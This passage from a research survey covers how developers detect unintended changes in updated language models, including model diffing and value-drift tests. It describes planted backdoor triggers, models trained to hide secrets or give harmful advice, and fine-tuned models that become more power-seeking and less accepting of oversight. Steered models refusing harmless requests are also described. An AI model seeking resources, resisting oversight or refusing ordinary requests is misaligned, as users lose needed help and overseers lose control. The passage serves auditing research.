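A leakage limit of 5% allows an update to change every decision on a topic that makes up less than 5% of the out-of-scope traffic. Something close to this happened when Usama and Qadir taught Qwen 400 false facts. With anchoring, the overall leakage was 5.3%, slightly too high for a certificate. But the update changed 89% of the answers to questions of the same kind about other people and things, and those questions made up 3.6% of the traffic. A developer who cares about a particular topic therefore has to declare it as a group and certify it separately.

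A certificate also covers only the type of output tested. Usama and Qadir used reinforcement learning to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model's maths. The update leaked 3.4% on multiple-choice questions and received a 5% certificate, but it changed the substance of 36.3% of short factual answers outside its scope. Self-disagreement accounts for only about 6 percentage points of that.

### Why open-ended chat could not be certified

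For open-ended chat, the two versions answered 2,000 prompts in up to 256 tokens, and another language model judged whether each pair of answers had the same substance.

| Compared with the old model | Answers with changed substance, Qwen | Answers with changed substance, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with different batches | 21.4% | 11.4% |
| Tiny random changes to the weights | 23.2% | 27.6% |
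| Plain updates | 40–45% | 45–51% |
| Updates anchored on multiple-choice prompts | 23–25% | 28–36% |

Even an unchanged model exceeds a 5% or 10% limit, so no update could pass. Anchoring still helped, and on Qwen the anchored updates changed about as many answers as tiny random changes did. Usama and Qadir did not check the judge against human ratings, so it is uncertain how many of these differences would matter to a person.

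Better serving software would solve only part of the problem. According to *MarginGate* (2026), programs such as vLLM and SGLang have begun to offer modes in which the batch no longer affects the output, which would remove self-disagreement. But the models with tiny random changes ran in the same batches as the original and still gave different answers to about a quarter of the prompts. Long answers are so sensitive to small changes in the weights that almost any update would fail a 5% limit. A workable test could measure how much more an update changes the answers than random changes do, or compare only the decisions in an answer, such as whether it recommends seeing a doctor.

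### Whether the changes are good

Low leakage shows that an update left most decisions outside its scope unchanged, but not that it improved the decisions inside. One anchored medical update of Qwen was certified on the held-back queries with 2.0% leakage, yet its medical accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, well within the range of chance. Leakage also includes any wrong answers outside the scope that the update corrected.

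Comparing the accuracy of two model versions requires labels only for the inputs on which they disagree. As Balachandran (2026) explains in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, when both versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so that input doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. If two versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 queries, the new version's accuracy on the full 10,000 can be at most three percentage points lower, and an expert has to check at most 300 answers to find the exact difference.

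Balachandran's method, DISCERN, first measures how often the old and new versions of a model disagree, which requires no labels. If that rate is reliably below the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, DISCERN approves the update. Otherwise, it uses labels for a random sample of the disagreements. Balachandran tested it on classifiers, including language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. Where the two versions disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when inputs were labeled regardless of disagreement. DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of 660 test runs with updates that lowered accuracy by at least two percentage points. Its guarantee doesn't cover open-ended answers.

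The two methods can give opposite results for the same update. The plain medical update of Qwen raised accuracy outside medicine, so DISCERN would give no grounds for rejecting it there, but the update's 9.9% leakage is too high for a 5% certificate. An anchored update that made medical answers worse could pass the leakage test and fail DISCERN. A developer who promises both better medical answers and unchanged legal ones needs both tests.

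Quality tests can also mislead if the developer treats a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update that was slightly too harmful in one of 32 groups of users. A rule that released updates unless it detected significant harm released this one 99.7% of the time. A rule that required positive evidence of acceptable quality in every group, and otherwise kept the old model, released it 2.6% of the time. But the stricter rule needs a lot of data. On a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model in every run because there were too few test cases to certify a new one.

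## How are unforeseen changes in a language model found?

A leakage test counts the decisions an update changed but doesn't show how they changed. If 5% of the answers outside the declared scope differ, the developer still doesn't know whether the new answers are shorter, ruder or more likely to help with fraud. A benchmark can measure each of these changes, but only if someone thinks to test for it beforehand. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering.

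Model diffing looks for differences between two models without a list of things to check. Some methods compare the text the models write, and others compare their activations. Researchers usually test both on model organisms, which are models they have trained to behave in a known and unusual way.

### Proposing a difference and testing it blind

The sentence-proposing methods for text datasets also work on the answers of two models. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, turned them into a pipeline for checking updates:

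1. Sort a large bank of prompts into contexts, which are groups of prompts with similar meanings.
2. Have both versions answer every prompt under the same settings.
3. For each context, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask for a hypothesis about how the two versions differ.
4. Give a second language model the hypothesis, a new prompt and one answer, without revealing which version wrote it. The second model scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one version rather than the other.
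5. Test whether the scores separate the two versions better than chance, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all the hypotheses from a prompt bank, with a false discovery rate of 5%.
6. Summarize the surviving hypotheses by theme.

As in the later work on text datasets, the test in step 4 uses only material that played no part in step 3.

To check the pipeline, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. They tested 36 personas four times each, and searched for each one in 35 contexts that concerned other personas. In all 144 runs, at least one context revealed the planted persona, and on average 65% did. The other hypotheses mostly described related but vaguer traits. The test was easy because a persona affects nearly every answer, and almost every context produced a validated hypothesis.

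The real updates were harder. Reasoning distillation trained Llama 3.1 8B on step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by altering its weights directly. Unlearning was meant to make Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from statements about personality and values, from BOLD (openings that invite stereotypes) and from TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). These are the average numbers of hypotheses that passed the test:

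| Update | Personality and values (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

As expected, the distilled model reasoned step by step and stayed on topic. It also rejected harm more consistently and expressed support for human supervision. Pope and colleagues suggest that it learned this behaviour from DeepSeek's model, which had learned from human feedback. But if the original Llama had not been trained as an assistant, answers from almost any well-behaved assistant might have had the same effect.

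Knowledge editing had the most surprising side effects. The edited model's text often drifted to Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, apparently because of the edited facts, one of which concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. The model also justified harm or deception more readily. A conventional benchmark that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for the personality statements showed almost no change. The unlearned model's apparent values stayed the same, but more of its BOLD completions were blank or factually wrong.

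A validated hypothesis helps tell the versions apart, but parts of it may be false. One hypothesis about the original Llama combined narrative asides, contradictory claims and occasional support for problematic statements. It could have passed validation even if only the asides were more common. A developer who cares about the problematic statements should test that part separately.

### Sentences compared with autoencoder features

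An alternative to asking for descriptions is to count the features of a sparse autoencoder in the two versions' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared this method with one that uses only language models. In the second method, a language model lists the differences within each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group. They gave both methods answers to 1,000 real chat prompts and checked the resulting hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

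Kempf and colleagues scored each hypothesis on two measures:

frequency = share of prompts on which the behaviour distinguishes the two answers

accuracy = share of those prompts on which the hypothesis names the right version

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score by subtracting how often one version of the model shows a behaviour from how often the other does. A behaviour with a frequency of 4% and an accuracy of 100% then scores four percentage points, as does one with a frequency of 100% and an accuracy of 52%, even though the first could be rare but dangerous and the second barely differs between the versions.

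The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but described changes differently. When a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began using more tables, the language-model method reported tables that organize information, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Both methods detected harmful advice from a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. The language-model method's hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. The average length of answers had also fallen from 496 tokens to 68, but only the language-model method detected this change.

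Both methods failed to detect that a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume its user was a woman. They did find real side effects of the training, namely shorter answers and more factual errors. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers, and few of the prompts could have elicited it.

### How many findings are false

Many systems for exploring a model's behaviour use no statistical test and accept a finding when a language model rates the evidence as convincing. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in single models, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When they retested each finding with 100 new queries, the estimated false discovery rates ranged from 40% to 95%, depending on the method. Searching for differences between versions of a model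 raises the same problem because it also produces many untested guesses.

Their first remedy was to spend half of the queries on finding hypotheses and the other half on testing them. The tests use e-values, which grow with the evidence but average at most 1 if there is no effect. (The running score in the leakage test is an e-value.) To limit the false discovery rate to α among K hypotheses, a procedure called eBH reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which each of them is at least:

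K / (α × k)

With 20 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, while four findings need only 50 each. The guarantee holds even if the hypotheses overlap, as an agent's guesses usually do.

This reduced false discoveries to around the chosen limit, but the methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average, partly because the user must set K in advance. Someone who allows for 100 hypotheses but tests only 20 has to meet thresholds five times as high as necessary.

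Madras and colleagues therefore designed DISCO, which uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. Choosing when to stop based on the results could invalidate the guarantee. To prevent this, the basic version tells the agent that picks the next hypothesis only whether the evidence is weak, moderate or strong, and hides the target model's answers from it. DISCO also stops testing a hypothesis after a fixed number of rounds, or sooner if the evidence is very strong. On average across five text and image tasks, it made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same 10% limit.

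### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed bank of prompts can't reveal a change that none of its prompts trigger. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built diffing agents, language models that write their own prompts and compare the answers of two models. An agent has at most ten turns, and in each it can request up to five parallel samples from both models. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ, to beware of small samples, and to state what differs and under which conditions. It can also report that it found no difference.

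The team ran the agent from 50 different starting prompts for each pair of models. One difference was that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when someone mentioned self-harm. When asked for stories about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them "Elias Thorne". The agent rarely reported a difference when the two models were identical.

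To test the agent against known answers, the team planted 21 combinations of a trigger and a behaviour. The triggers included short prompts, quotation marks and any mention of an animal. The behaviours included answering in French, avoiding the letter "e" and using British spelling. A separate language model checked each prompt and added a hidden instruction only if the trigger was present. The agent earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the trigger, or a quarter for a description that was correct but too narrow.

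The agent was much better at identifying what had changed than which prompts triggered the change, though it sometimes found both. One model answered in French when the prompt was under 30 words, and the agent reported French answers to prompts of up to about 175 characters. In a later test with subtler behaviours, a model switched its Python indentation between two and four spaces when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the unusual indentation but attributed it to Python code in general.

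The trigger is understandably harder to find than the behaviour. A single French answer reveals the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the prompt's length, language or topic. The agent has to vary these one at a time, and it has few turns to do it. Google DeepMind cautions that the result may depend on the particular triggers and behaviours. If it holds more widely, it is a serious limitation, because the trigger defines the region of inputs that the update affected. A developer who knows only that a model sometimes answers in French can't tell how many users will encounter the problem or whether it falls within the declared scope.

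Access to both the original and the altered model helped with the subtle behaviours. An agent that could query only the altered model did worse on almost every combination. In the indentation test, this agent instead reported that the model called nearly every cat and dog in its stories "Barnaby".

The agent also missed the Gemma model's assumption that its user was a woman, although it could have asked a question that might have revealed it, such as what to wear to a wedding. It instead reported shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model was an AI. Google DeepMind argues that the model organism was at fault because its training had also caused larger, more noticeable changes. This is a fair criticism of the test, but ordinary updates also change many things at once, and a search that stops at the most noticeable difference can miss a more important one.

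### One dictionary for two models

A change may affect a model's internal calculations without clearly affecting the text it writes, but it may still be detectable in the model's token probabilities. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the probabilities that two versions of a model give to every possible next token. It found that the differences can reveal the aim of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), even on unrelated text. When a model had learned two separate topics, the method could tell them apart. In a similar trial by Kempf and colleagues, however, the tokens on which two models disagreed most were mainly related to formatting.

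Activations contain more information than token probabilities but are harder to read. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. The analyst runs the same text through both versions and records their activations for each token, x_old and x_new. The crosscoder encodes the pair as one list of features z, and rebuilds each version's activations from that list:

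x̂_old = W_old × z
x̂_new = W_new × z

Each feature i has two directions, dᵢ,old and dᵢ,new, which are what it adds to the activations of the old and the new model. The original training method minimizes this loss:

loss = ‖x_old − x̂_old‖² + ‖x_new − x̂_new‖² + λ × Σ zᵢ × (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

The first two terms are the errors in rebuilding the activations. The third is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets its strength. If only the new model uses a concept, the feature has nothing to add to the old model's activations, so dᵢ,old should shrink to zero. The usual measure of this is the relative norm:

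Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,new‖ / (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

A value near 0.5 means the two versions share the feature, a value near 1 means it belongs to the new version, and a value near 0 means it belongs to the old one.

### Features that only look new

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained a crosscoder on two versions of Gemma 2 2B, one from before its training as a chat assistant and one from after. Thousands of features appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most had no recognizable meaning, and the original model also had most of them. The sparsity penalty had created the apparent differences.

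It can erase a weak but real feature. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.4 in the old model and 1.0 in the new one, and a feature contributes a to the old model's activations and b to the new one's. With λ = 1, the crosscoder minimizes:

(0.4 − a)² + (1.0 − b)² + a + b

The best solution is a = 0 and b = 0.5. The relative norm is then 1, so the concept looks entirely new even though the old model already had it at 40% of the strength.

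The penalty can also lead the crosscoder to split a shared concept into two features. If the penalty for representing the concept is a in one version of the model and b in the other, the total is a + b whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or a separate feature for each version. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder may show one concept as lost and another as gained.

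To detect such errors, Dumas and colleagues measured how well each feature accounts for the activations of either model. They then retrained the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features, on average k per token, and sets the rest to zero. In the full paper, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), the new loss consists of the errors in rebuilding each model's activations and a small term that brings unused features back into use. Without a penalty on size, the feature in the example contributes 0.4 and 1.0, so its relative norm is 0.71. Training now discourages splitting the concept, because that would take up two of the k places instead of one.

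With BatchTopK, the false chat-only features disappeared and more real ones appeared. One responded strongly to a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and not at all to the claim that it is in Paris. Others responded to harmful requests or to personal questions about the model's experiences. When Dumas and colleagues added a harmful-request feature to the model's activations, it refused to answer a question about making cheese. This technique, called steering, tests whether a feature can influence behaviour.

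BatchTopK crosscoders are still biased towards shared features, because one shared feature reduces the error for both models. Dumas and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences, x_new − x_old. To compare the methods, they added each one's rebuilt difference to the original model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the output probabilities came to the chat model's own. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. The part of the difference that the crosscoder did not rebuild also closed 60%, so the crosscoder missed much that affects behaviour.

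Better training doesn't remove every false finding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a feature for confessing past faults that appears only in the updated model. The updated model may not use this feature, and the original may be able to represent the same behaviour differently. The review recommends treating features that seem unique to one model as hypotheses to test.

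### Small changes and unrelated models

Narrow fine-tuning is difficult for a crosscoder because it affects few tokens, so a feature that captures the change does little to reduce the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the features for differences between the versions and added a second loss:

delta loss = ‖(x_new − x_old) − (W_new − W_old) × z′‖²

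Here z′ is the list of features with the shared ones set to zero, so only the reserved features can account for the change. The training text includes answers from both versions of the model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

Delta-Crosscoder found features linked to the planted behaviour in all ten model organisms tested, while earlier crosscoders did so in four to six. Kassem and colleagues counted a success only if the link was supported both by steering with the feature and by the texts that activated it most strongly. In models trained on bad advice, one feature increased harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Steering the original model with the first feature also made it give harmful answers, so fine-tuning had apparently activated an existing tendency rather than created a new one.

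The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero, but here that means the method missed none of the ten organisms. In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three features examined had any effect on behaviour. A more convincing check compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature appeared to be specific to one copy.

When a company replaces its model with a competitor's, the two models may differ in almost every respect. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes no sense, because the same position in the two lists of activations can mean different things. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) gave each model its own set of features alongside a shared set. In simulated data, this method found more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it also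 mislabeled more shared concepts.

On real models, researchers found a feature in Qwen3 8B that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama 3.1 8B for the belief that America is exceptional. Earlier research had led them to expect ideological differences, but not a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened that feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

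Most of the features assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The party feature appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four, but narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Finding nothing with one crosscoder is therefore not enough to show that nothing changed. A feature assigned only to Qwen means that Llama has no matching direction for that concept, but Llama may still have the concept.

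### Traces of narrow training

A much simpler method can work when the fine-tuning data all concern one topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens. The analyst runs 10,000 random web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning, subtracts the old activations from the new for each of the first five tokens, and averages the differences. Existing tools then translate these averages into likely tokens. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts were unrelated to finance. Steering a model with the difference can also reveal the topic. A model trained to prefer cats, when steered this way, put a "cozy cat coffee" into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

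The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested it on 33 model organisms and graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant it had roughly identified the topic or behaviour.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
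| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These traces look like a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by producing a constant signal for cakes, whatever the input. When the researchers removed this signal, the three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

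The remedy of adding unrelated texts also makes the traces harder to find. One unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agent no longer scored above 2 on average. Broad training as a chat assistant left few traces or none. Developers usually train on a mixture of tasks, so the 91% figure is a poor guide to how well the method would work on an ordinary product update. This concern also applies to Delta-Crosscoder, whose ten test models had the same kinds of narrow training.

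### Putting an activation difference into words

Crosscoder features still need labels, and the Activation Difference Lens produces single tokens and odd texts that someone has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder produces a description directly. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to contain information that helps rebuild it.

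The verbalizer is trained on single activations, so it was not obvious that it would also work on differences. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) first tested it on analogies such as king − man + woman. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected fourth word ("queen" in this example), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

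They then compared four models with versions trained to conceal a secret word, using 20 words per model. For most words, at least one description of the difference named the secret. The best activations often came from tokens before the user's prompt, so an auditor doesn't need to guess which question would provoke the hidden behaviour. The descriptions also mentioned "book" for nearly every version, so its appearance was not evidence that it was the secret. Further training on activation differences raised the share of Qwen 2.5 7B's descriptions that named the right word from 9% to 36% on versions it had not trained on, but raised Gemma 3 12B's share only from 6% to 10%.

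Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used three versions of Qwen trained on bad advice to compare the method with others, including an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. These are the average grades, again from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Agent with prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
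| Risky financial advice | 4.2 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Extreme sports | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The autoencoder's descriptions usually began with a label such as "blog-style tone" and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent that read them often treated the label as the main finding. Three versions of one small model are too few to settle which method is best, but all three ways of reading activations did at least as well as questioning the models, and usually much better.

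### When to compare outputs and when to compare activations

Comparing outputs requires only the ability to send prompts, so customers and outside auditors can do it for closed models. Methods based on activations require the weights of both versions, or at least the developer's cooperation.

Comparing outputs can also be cheap. Pope and colleagues spent about $0.09 to propose and test each hypothesis, so 200 hypotheses cost about $18. Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens for each pair of models. The Activation Difference Lens needs no training. A natural language autoencoder can often be reused across several light updates of the same model, but it failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained far more extensively.

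Output-based methods currently have stronger safeguards against false findings. They produce descriptions of differences that anyone can test on new prompts, and procedures such as eBH limit the share of findings that are false. A crosscoder feature needs a separate steering test, and even a successful test shows only that the feature can change behaviour, not that the update changed behaviour through that feature.

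Tests on identical models are useful for both kinds of method but not very demanding, because any real update will change something. *Position* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) recommends placebo controls, which separate the effect of a particular update from the general effects of further training. For example, a developer could train a copy of the old model on neutral text for as long as the update's training lasted. Any new feature or behavior in the updated model that also appears in this copy is probably not specific to the update.

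Output-based methods can miss assumptions that a model doesn't state. Like any method that relies on a sample, they can also miss rare behaviours. Reading activations can reveal a hidden preference without the right prompt, but it can miss changes that are too diffuse, that are in another layer, or that a particular training run happens not to pick up. None of these activation studies tested the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman, so we don't know whether they would have found that assumption, which three output-based methods missed.

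Developers with access to the weights can combine the two approaches, as the agent with the Activation Difference Lens did when it used five prompts to check its ideas. Activations are a good source of hypotheses, and blind tests on new prompts can then show whether the behaviour changed and on which inputs.

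## Can localization show which value-relevant concepts an updated AI system treats differently?

Open-ended discovery looks for changes that nobody predicted, but developers can often predict which changes would worry them most. These are changes in how a model handles the concepts its moral judgments depend on, such as harm, honesty or consent. A developer can have the old and updated versions of a model judge the same cases and check which kinds of case get different verdicts, much as the lender's analyst compared default rates group by group.

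### Two changes behind one verdict

Suppose someone selling a car says truthfully that it passed its inspection in spring, but doesn't mention that the brakes have failed since. An AI assistant judges this acceptable before an update and unacceptable after it. The update may have broadened the assistant's concept of deception to include half-truths. Or both versions may count the seller's statement as deceptive, but the new one gives deception more weight against other considerations, such as the buyer's duty to ask questions.

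The two changes have different side effects. If the coverage changed, the model would also reject more half-truths when a company uses it to screen advertisements for deception. If only the weight changed, the screening would stay the same, but the model might start to object to surprise parties, which it already recognized as deceptive.

A developer can tell the changes apart by asking two questions about every case, "Is this deceptive?" and "Is this acceptable?", in separate conversations so that one answer doesn't influence the other. The share of cases that a version finds unacceptable then splits into parts:

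P(unacceptable) = P(deceptive) × P(unacceptable | deceptive) + P(not deceptive) × P(unacceptable | not deceptive)

A change in coverage changes P(deceptive), and a change in weight changes P(unacceptable | deceptive). As with virtual and real drift, the first can be mistaken for the second. Suppose the old version calls 50 of 100 cases deceptive and rejects 40 of them (80%). The new version calls 30 more cases deceptive, for a total of 80, and rejects 52 of them (65%). If both versions reject the same 40 of the original 50 cases, deception has not lost weight, and the rate fell only because the 30 added cases are milder. The developer should therefore measure weight on the cases that both versions call deceptive.

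### An invented example with twelve cells

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer writes prompts about four kinds of untruth (outright lies, exaggerations, half-truths and flattery) at three levels of stakes (low, medium and high), with 100 different prompts in each of the twelve cells. Both versions of the AI system judge whether the behaviour in each prompt is acceptable.

| | High-stakes half-truths | Each of the other 11 cells | All 12 cells |
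|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Verdicts that flip to "unacceptable" | 35 | 4 | 79 |
| Verdicts that flip to "acceptable" | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Net change | +31 points | 0 | +2.6 points |
| p-value of a paired test | 0.00003% | 100% | 0.8% |

The overall rate of "unacceptable" judgments rises by only 2.6 percentage points. If the two versions had judged different prompts and both rates were near 50%, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in five.

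Because both versions judged the same prompts, a paired test can ignore the prompts on which they agree and look at the direction of the flips. If the update made no difference, a flip would be equally likely to go either way. In the high-stakes half-truths, 35 of 39 flips go the same way, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in three million times. This is well below the 0.42% threshold that the Bonferroni correction sets for twelve cells, and no other cell meets it. A paired test on all the prompts together also gives a low p-value, but it doesn't show where the change is.

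The eight flips in each of the other cells may be ordinary variation between runs, which the developer can check by running the old version twice. Such a map is also coarse. A cell with four flips in one direction would need at least 19 in the other to pass, so the developer would probably miss a ten-point shift in a single cell.

The answers to "Is this deceptive?" in the changed cell now help to explain the shift:

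| Flips on "Is this deceptive?" | Flips on "Is this acceptable?" | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to "deceptive", 3 back | 35 to "unacceptable", 4 back | Coverage |
| 4 each way | 35 to "unacceptable", 4 back | Weight, or a different concept |
| 34 to "deceptive", 3 back | 4 each way | Coverage, with no effect on the verdict |

The developer has to look at the 35 prompts individually to distinguish between the two explanations in the second row. If both versions classify a half-truth as deceptive and only the new one rejects it, the weight given to deception has probably increased. If neither classifies it as deceptive, some other concept, perhaps harm, must have changed the verdict.

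The first row has a second possible explanation, which is that a model might call a statement deceptive to express disapproval of it. The low-stakes cells can help distinguish the two explanations, because higher stakes make a half-truth worse but no more deceptive. If the concept has grown to include half-truths, the answers to "Is this deceptive?" should change at every level of stakes. If they change only when the stakes are high, the model is probably using the word to express disapproval of the harm.

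### Stances during training

The largest published maps of this kind are coarser and concern opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced when models acquire their stances on political and social topics. They collected prompts written by people in 75 countries and kept those that call for a judgment, such as whether to stop immigration, rather than a fact, such as the current immigration rate. From these they chose 50 questions on each of 11 topics, 550 in all.

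At regular checkpoints during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The average over all answers on a topic is what Bhatia and colleagues call the model's value on it. They describe changes with two measures:

drift magnitude = average probability of a stance at the end − average probability at the start

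drift time = training steps until the stance comes close to its highest or lowest level / all training steps

They applied these measures to two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better.

Supervised fine-tuning set most of the stances, often very early. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. This change was nearly complete after 9% of the training (a drift time of 0.09). Training on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The training data explain the contrast well, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral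 and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets are used to teach models to follow instructions, and a developer could easily overlook the opinions they contain.

Preference training on two popular datasets changed the stances much less, and the paper describes the drift as minimal or absent. That fits abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 in the reported results. It fits climate change less well, because one of the three training algorithms raised support by 0.27, more than Alpaca raised support for immigration.

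The changes were probably small because the better and worse answers in a pair usually take the same stance and differ in style. To test this, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, the DPO (direct preference optimization) algorithm raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO, which penalizes departures from the starting model much as anchoring does, left it unchanged. Preference training can therefore move stances considerably if the data contrast them.

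Eleven topics can locate a change only roughly. For example, if a model became more favourable to refugees and less favourable to migrant workers, its average for immigration could stay the same.

### A test that measures its own precision

Published figures on changes in a model's values seldom come with an estimate of the smallest change the test could have detected. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows a remedy from laboratory scales, which technicians check against themselves and against known weights. A disposition here is a stable tendency to behave in some way, and the main experiments test three:

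- **Self-interest.** Does the model turn down resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs? This test has 30 questions, each in six wordings.
- **Acceptance of oversight.** Does the model accept that its operator may stop or modify it? This also has 30 questions in six wordings.
- **Harmful requests.** Does the model refuse them? This has 35 requests in one wording each.

The null test compares each model with itself: the model answers every question twice, and the two rounds should differ only by chance. Across 40 versions and settings, the share of aligned answers on self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points between rounds. The confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, as expected at the 5% level.

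The known weights are the shares of harmful answers in the training data. Kaplan trained copies of two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The main comparisons are with a copy trained only on correct answers. This separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of further training, like the placebo controls that Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend.

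For each comparison, the smallest change the test would detect four times out of five is 2.8 times the standard error. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned step by step before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. The calculation treats the question as the unit because six wordings of one question provide much less information than six different questions. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

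A preliminary run with 282 prompts across seven dimensions shows why results by dimension matter. Fully harmful training lowered the overall share of aligned answers by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. (The match with the figure in the invented example is a coincidence.) But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the second figure was borderline. Because one of seven dimensions may stand out partly by chance, Kaplan wrote new questions for these two. On the new questions, self-interest worsened by 12 points, and the change in oversight was too small to be reliable.

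These dimensions are still broad. If a model accepts an offer of more computing power than its task needs, it may no longer classify the offer as excessive, or it may still do so but give that less weight. The test records the same answer in both cases. Adding a question about whether the offer exceeds what the task needs would help separate them.

### A change that reasoning hides

Qwen's results depended heavily on whether it reasoned before answering. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest. The last row instead shows movement along directions in the model's activations that distinguish power-seeking answers from others, as a share of the movement after fully harmful training.

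| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
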